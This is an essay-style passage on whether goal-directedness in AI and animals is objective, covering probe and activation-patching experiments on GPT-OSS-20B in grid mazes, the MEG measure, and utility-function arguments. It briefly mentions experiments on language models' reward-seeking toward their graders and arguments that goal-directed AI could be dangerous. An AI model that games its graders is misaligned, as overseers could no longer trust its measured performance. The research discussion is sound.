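The line between Class II and Class III also depends on how an observer describes the system. An observer can describe a rat's learning as a change in the rule by which it responds to a lever. The observer can also count the strengths of the connections in the rat's brain as part of its memory, so that one fixed rule governs how its memory and behaviour change together. Both descriptions fit the rat, so even an observer who looks inside it still has to decide which parts are the rule and which are the state the rule acts on.

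### A language model's map of its surroundings

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural and internal approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model whose parameters anyone can download. At each step, the model received a text map of a grid showing the walls, its own position and a goal square, then chose one of four directions. The researchers compared its choices with the shortest routes to the goal.

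| Grid size | Moves on a shortest route |
|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% |

Walls also lowered the model's accuracy, from 100 per cent of moves in open grids to 66.6 per cent in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the layout of the task and not to an accidental feature of the map.

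The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs. It made few mistakes in this test, but three-quarters of them took it towards the key. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67 per cent of runs, compared with the 50 per cent one might expect if it were indifferent to the key.

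Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association may compete with the instruction to reach the goal. The same behaviour could also come from a weak desire for keys or a false belief that the model needs one.

The researchers trained a probe, a small model that reads a piece of information from a network's internal activity, to find out how the model represented its surroundings. They recorded activity in a middle layer just before the model began to reason, and gave this to the probe together with the coordinates of a square. The probe classified the square as a wall, open space, the goal or the model's own position. Repeating this for every square produced a decoded map.

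The decoded map was about 70 per cent accurate. It was poor on walls, but the likeliest positions it gave for the goal and the model itself were on average less than two steps off, even in the largest grids. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted signals, reached 39 per cent in the setting where the better probe peaked at about 76 per cent.

After the model reasoned, the map that researchers could read from its activity was less accurate. But another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, up from 42 per cent before reasoning, where chance would be 25 per cent. The model's activity seems to shift from representing the general layout towards representing the move it is about to make.

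The decoded map can help distinguish a failure of knowledge from a failure to pursue the goal. If the model's internal map is wrong, a move that is mistaken on the real grid may be sensible on that map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the mistaken moves were on a shortest route in the decoded map, and the figure ranged from 37.4 to 88.4 per cent across different kinds of grid. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures come from inaccurate representations and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

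The percentage is not enough to support this conclusion. Some moves that were wrong on the real grid would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Depending on the grid's size, between 61 and 87 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. At every size, the real grid accounted for at least as many of the model's moves as the decoded map did. If the model were using the decoded map to choose its moves, that map should have predicted them better than the real grid did.

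Arghal and colleagues think the decoded map does worse because it shows only one position for the goal and one for the model, while the model's own representation is blurred. When they allowed several likely positions for each, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions gives each move more chances to count as right, so we would expect this improvement even if the model did not use the map.

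### Information that a system does not use

A probe can find information that does not affect what a system does. An engineer might be able to work out what kind of engine a target ship has from the sound signal inside a homing torpedo, but the steering mechanism responds only to which side is louder. Similarly, a network that has just read a map will probably carry traces of it in its activity, whether or not those traces guide its next move. A powerful probe may also combine separate pieces of information that the network never combines.

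To find out whether information affects a network's choices, a researcher has to change it and see what happens. Arghal and colleagues did this by activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activity with activity recorded in a different situation. They used pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the model or the goal and required different moves. If the replaced activity was guiding the choice, the model should have made the move that suited the other grid.

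Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the points where the probes had read the map. Patching all the layers at once did change it, but this is not much more informative than showing the model the other grid. Patching left the move unchanged in all 144 cases where both grids required the same move, so the method did not simply disrupt the model. These experiments cannot show whether the information that guides the model is spread over many layers, as the researchers suggest, or is somewhere other than where the probe found the map.

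Even a successful intervention might not settle what the goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that reliably finds cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. A researcher who located this inner state and changed it to "something red" would redirect the mouse, and so have good evidence that the state guides its search. But whether the mouse had been seeking cheese or yellow things would still depend partly on its surroundings.

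Internal evidence is most useful when two explanations fit the behaviour equally well, such as a false belief and a missing goal, or a planner and a lookup table that copies its behaviour. But the evidence has to show that an internal state affects behaviour, which requires changing the state and watching what the system does. Højmark and colleagues' experiments on reward-seeking come closer to this, because they changed what models believed about their graders. The test is easy with a thermostat, because anyone can turn the dial and see the heater respond. Arghal and colleagues have not yet found an equivalent part in GPT-OSS-20B.

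## Whether goals are in the system or in the description

A measure such as MEG gives a number for how goal-directed a system is. People disagree about whether that number measures a property of the system, as a thermometer measures the temperature of a room, or how well the system fits a description that somebody has chosen. One argument for the second view is that, for any behaviour, there is some utility function that fits it.

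### A utility function for a twitching robot

Imagine a robot that lies on the floor and twitches left or right at each step, following a table of random numbers like the one Ashby used for the homeostat. Nobody would suppose that it is trying to achieve anything. Yet the AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for a utility function that it maximizes perfectly. Let *h* be the whole history of the world up to some moment, and *a* an action the robot might take next. Then

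*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the robot would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

If the table begins "left, right, right", the robot earns one point for each of these twitches, so after three steps it has 3 points, the maximum possible. A robot that twitched right first would miss the first point and could not recover it later. The same scoring method works for a torpedo, a rat or a stone.

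The recipe works only if the history determines what the robot does next. If the robot chose by tossing a coin, no utility function could make tossing the coin better than every alternative. But a function that gives 0 to everything would still fit, because it makes all actions equally good.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system by the environment it supposedly believes it is in and an event it supposedly wants to happen at least once, then ask whether its behaviour is the best possible given that belief and goal. Every system has at least one description, possibly trivial, under which its behaviour is optimal, but only a deterministic system has one under which no other behaviour would do as well.

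An observer can usually describe a system's goals and beliefs in many ways, partly because different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. For example, a mouse that runs to a cat can be described as wanting cheese and mistaking the cat for it. McGregor and colleagues welcome this variety because they think an observer may choose how to apply the intentional stance as well as whether to take it.

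Shah used the argument against a common line of reasoning about advanced AI. Coherence arguments show that if an agent's choices do not maximize any expected utility, some other strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better. A very intelligent system should correct any such failure that people could notice, so it should look to them like a utility maximizer. Some people concluded that it would also be goal-directed, and dangerous if its goal were even slightly wrong. Shah objected that the twitching robot maximizes utility too, so maximizing utility does not by itself show that a system pursues a goal. The objection does not apply to the separate argument that people are especially likely to build goal-directed systems.

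### Restricting the goals that count

The usual reply is that only some utility functions count as goals. MacDermott and colleagues mention two ways of restricting them. One is to exclude utility functions that depend on the system's own actions. If the utility function may depend only on where the robot is, and twitching does not move the robot, then every allowed utility function assigns the same value to all twitches, and the robot scores 0.

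This works only if the twitches leave no trace. If each twitch scratched a mark on the floor and the utility function could depend on those marks, the robot would again get the maximum score, because the marks would record everything it had done. The observer therefore has to decide which features of the world a goal can be about.

The other restriction is to penalize complicated utility functions. The twitching robot's function has to include the whole table of random numbers, so it is no simpler than a list of the twitches. It is also useless for prediction, since nobody can work out its next value without already knowing the next twitch. *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply to Shah, proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a utility maximizer. If a robot makes only one kind of twitch, a program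 that repeatedly prints "twitch" is shorter than one that models the world and works out the best action.

The reply also offers a looser test, under which a system seems goal-directed to someone if assuming it has a goal is that person's best way of predicting it. Shah answers that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but this model reflects how little they know about laptops. He distinguishes this from a case where assuming a goal predicts a system accurately and precisely in new situations, which is better evidence about the system itself.

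### Searle's falling stone

In 1990 the philosopher John Searle distinguished real mental states from "as-if" ones. A lawn is thirsty only in a manner of speaking, whereas a thirsty person really wants water. Searle argued that anyone who denies this distinction must accept that everything in the universe has desires. A dropped stone, for example, would want to reach the centre of the earth, and would follow the rule

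*S* = ½*gt*²

to get there, where *S* is the distance it has fallen, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Searle took this conclusion to be absurd, and so a good reason to keep the distinction.

Tomasik accepts the conclusion instead. He regards goals as conceptual frames that people impose on mechanical systems, and thinks these frames suit some systems better than others. In his view, a stone and a person differ only in their degree of complexity, intelligence, robustness and ability to monitor their own states. An apple on a tree has a "goal" of falling, but is not intelligent enough to free itself from its stem. Tomasik suggests that even choosing a college is a mechanical process, in which inclinations towards several colleges compete in the brain until the strongest wins.

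Searle's example is a good objection to the view that a system has a goal whenever someone can describe it as having one. It is less effective against Tomasik, who can say that the stone's goal is too slight to matter. But his scale needs more explanation. He points out that someone may long to discover the fundamental laws of physics without being able to follow first-grade maths, so intelligence seems to affect her chance of reaching the goal more than whether she has it. Robustness does not depend on how people frame the system, since the apple either gets past the stem or stays on the tree. Tomasik's scale therefore relies on facts about the systems, even though he locates goals in the description.

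### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency depends on a "reference frame", meaning a set of prior commitments. They take most of their definition of agency from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that an observer must make a choice when applying each of its conditions. For example, an observer could place the boundary of a person wielding a stick at the hand or at the tip of the stick.

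Their argument about goals has three steps.

1. An observer can interpret any system with outputs as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always gives the output "20°" could have the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits every system.
2. To exclude such cases, the observer needs a further principle. Researchers have tried preferring simple goals, assuming as little as possible about behaviour beyond the goal, and asking whether the goal is useful for explaining the system.
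3. The choice of principle is arbitrary, so whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed also depends on an arbitrary choice.

The first two steps are well supported, but the third does not follow from them. Several principles for choosing a reference frame may be available even though some are better than others, and Abel and colleagues leave open which are defensible. They also say they have not yet defined a reference frame precisely or proved their claim formally.

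The principles may also disagree less once an observer can intervene. If someone opens a window in winter, a working thermostat responds to the cold, while the broken one gives the same output as before. Observers who prefer simple goals and those who prefer useful goals would then both have reason to say that only the working thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20°.

### An empty grid, a stone and a black hole

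Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion by looking for problem cases for MEG. Besides the mouse in a grid without cheese, they imagine a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and a black hole that replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. In all three cases, random behaviour is as good as any other for reaching the goal.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores 0 for any goal its decisions cannot affect. This theorem covers the empty grid and the stone. Rajcic and Søgaard suspect that it may not cover the black hole, because an observer could treat the mouse's moves as leading to different states that happen to have the same utility.

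By its definition, MEG is also 0 when every policy achieves the same utility, however the mouse moves. The only model policy then chooses completely at random, so it predicts the mouse no better than random choice.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object to these zeros because 0 is the highest possible score in the grid without cheese, so every behaviour there counts as equally directed at the cheese. This is true, but it is a problem only for someone who reads the score without its maximum. A mouse that chooses at random between cheese and an empty square scores 0 out of a possible 1 bit, which is evidence that it does not care about the cheese. In the grid without cheese, it scores 0 out of a possible 0, which is no evidence either way.

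MEG has more difficulty with another example, in which two mice compete for one piece of cheese and the second sees the first move away from it. The first mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. The second mouse's best move depends on which is true, and the first mouse's best move depends on how the second will respond. The causal models behind MEG describe a single agent whose surroundings do not reason about it. Models from game theory can represent both mice, but the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. A low score could therefore mean that the observer chose an unsuitable model.

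### How finely to specify a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition added. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. A mouse may want a particular piece of cheese or any cheese, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. It may also want cheese only to relieve its hunger.

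An invented example shows how this affects MEG. Suppose that a mouse chooses once among three squares. It goes to one with cheddar with probability 0.6, to one with brie with probability 0.3, and to an empty one with probability 0.1. An observer could calculate its score for several goals:

| Goal | Best prediction for cheddar, brie and empty | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any cheese | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.22 |
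| Cheddar only | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.21 |
| A separate value for each square | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.29 |

The first two goals are clearly different but fit almost equally well. The third fits best, but it was bound to fit at least as well as the others, because the observer can choose the three values freely and could make them match either of the first two goals. Always choosing the goal with the highest score would therefore favour the most detailed description available.

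An experimenter could learn more by removing the cheddar. If the mouse then nearly always went to the brie, "any cheese" would be a better description than "cheddar only". Further experiments could test whether it wants the cheese now or later. But each experiment can distinguish only between descriptions that someone has thought of, and there is always another condition to add to a description.

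Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score shows only how a system relates to the framework used to observe it. They do not reject such measures, but they want researchers to state their assumptions and spend more effort watching how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations.

Their conclusion is partly right but too strong. Every score in the table is an objective fact about the mouse, since anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same figure. But nothing else in the table makes one row the mouse's real goal.

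### Whether goal-directed processes form a natural kind

Gold is a natural kind because all pieces of gold share an atomic structure that explains how they behave. If goal-directed processes had something similar in common, an observer would have a good reason to prefer descriptions that pick it out. Okasha gives three reasons to doubt that they do.

The processes that people call goal-directed may have nothing in common except that they remind us of someone pursuing a goal, in which case we project goals onto nature. There are three reasons to suspect this. First, biologists seldom use the term "goal-directed" outside neuroscience and psychology, although they constantly use the word "function". Second, the processes are very different from one another, ranging from a tadpole becoming a frog, a salamander regrowing a limb and a salmon finding its home stream to a person writing an article.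 Okasha holds that understanding how one of these works doesn't help us understand the others. Third, psychologists have found that people tend from a young age to see purpose where there is none.

Some of these doubts are stronger than others. Scientists may lack a common word for something real. A bias towards seeing purpose makes our intuitions less trustworthy but does not show that they are always wrong. The ethologist David McFarland went much further than Okasha, arguing that even people's belief in their own goals is a delusion that natural selection produced.

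The most serious doubt comes from the variety of the processes, but it does not apply equally to all of them. The same mathematics in control theory explains why a badly adjusted machine overshoots a moving light and why some patients with brain damage spill a glass of water, so understanding one feedback loop tells us something about others. Feedback loops may form a kind of their own, but that kind would include the thermostat and exclude some of the cases on Okasha's list.

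Okasha thinks goal-directed processes form a natural kind only if they share an internal mechanism. The best candidate is his own proposal, an inner representation of the goal state that helps cause the process. If there is no such mechanism, or if the mechanism picks out the wrong class of processes, he would give up the idea that goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world.

### What remains in dispute once the frame is fixed

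A measure can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. A passenger walking forward on a train that travels at 30 metres per second might be moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other.

The comparison supports the realist up to a point. Once an observer has fixed the boundary of the system, the possible goals and the rival descriptions, the score is as objective as the passenger's speed. But no general rule converts a score in one frame into a score in another. Someone who knew only that the mouse scored 0.22 for "any cheese" could not work out its score for "cheddar only". Also, frames for measuring speed are equally good for many purposes, but a list of the twitching robot's twitches is clearly a worse description than a simple rule that predicts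 them.

Realists can look inside the system for a reason to prefer one frame. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is enjoying the stop, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. From outside, the two cars behave identically, but the second will probably drive off once its couple settles the argument.

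Grace applies the same idea to an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for no more than it had for $5. If the program has separate internal preferences for saving money and for a better membership, and weighs them differently in each decision, it is wasting money by its own standard and has a reason to change. An observer can always say that it wanted exactly this series of purchases, but that description leaves out the reason to change.

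This is a good answer to the trivial-utility argument because it distinguishes the preferences a system has from those an observer can invent for it. But it depends on finding something inside the system that counts as a preference, and Grace admits that this is not always easy.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a more formal test. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world. A system passes if an observer can consistently read its internal states as beliefs about what it cannot see, and if its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. McGregor and colleagues note that systems can meet such consistency conditions fairly easily, and that more than one interpretation can meet them. Consistency alone therefore does not identify the system's own goal. López-Díaz and Gershenson would instead use the system's survival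 to determine the interpretation, which removes the observer's choice but excludes every machine that does not maintain itself.

Much of the dispute disappears when people state their frames. Searle and Tomasik can agree that a stone cannot get around an obstacle, and Rajcic and Søgaard can accept any particular MEG score as a correct calculation. Research could also show whether the systems people call goal-directed share a mechanism. If they do, we have a reason beyond convenience to prefer the frame that identifies that mechanism.

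Someone might hold that a system which behaves in every respect as if it had a goal still does not really have one. Okasha points out that no behavioural experiment could detect this difference, because a system that has a goal and one that only behaves as if it did are by definition alike in everything such an experiment can observe. He therefore regards whether the difference exists as a purely philosophical question.
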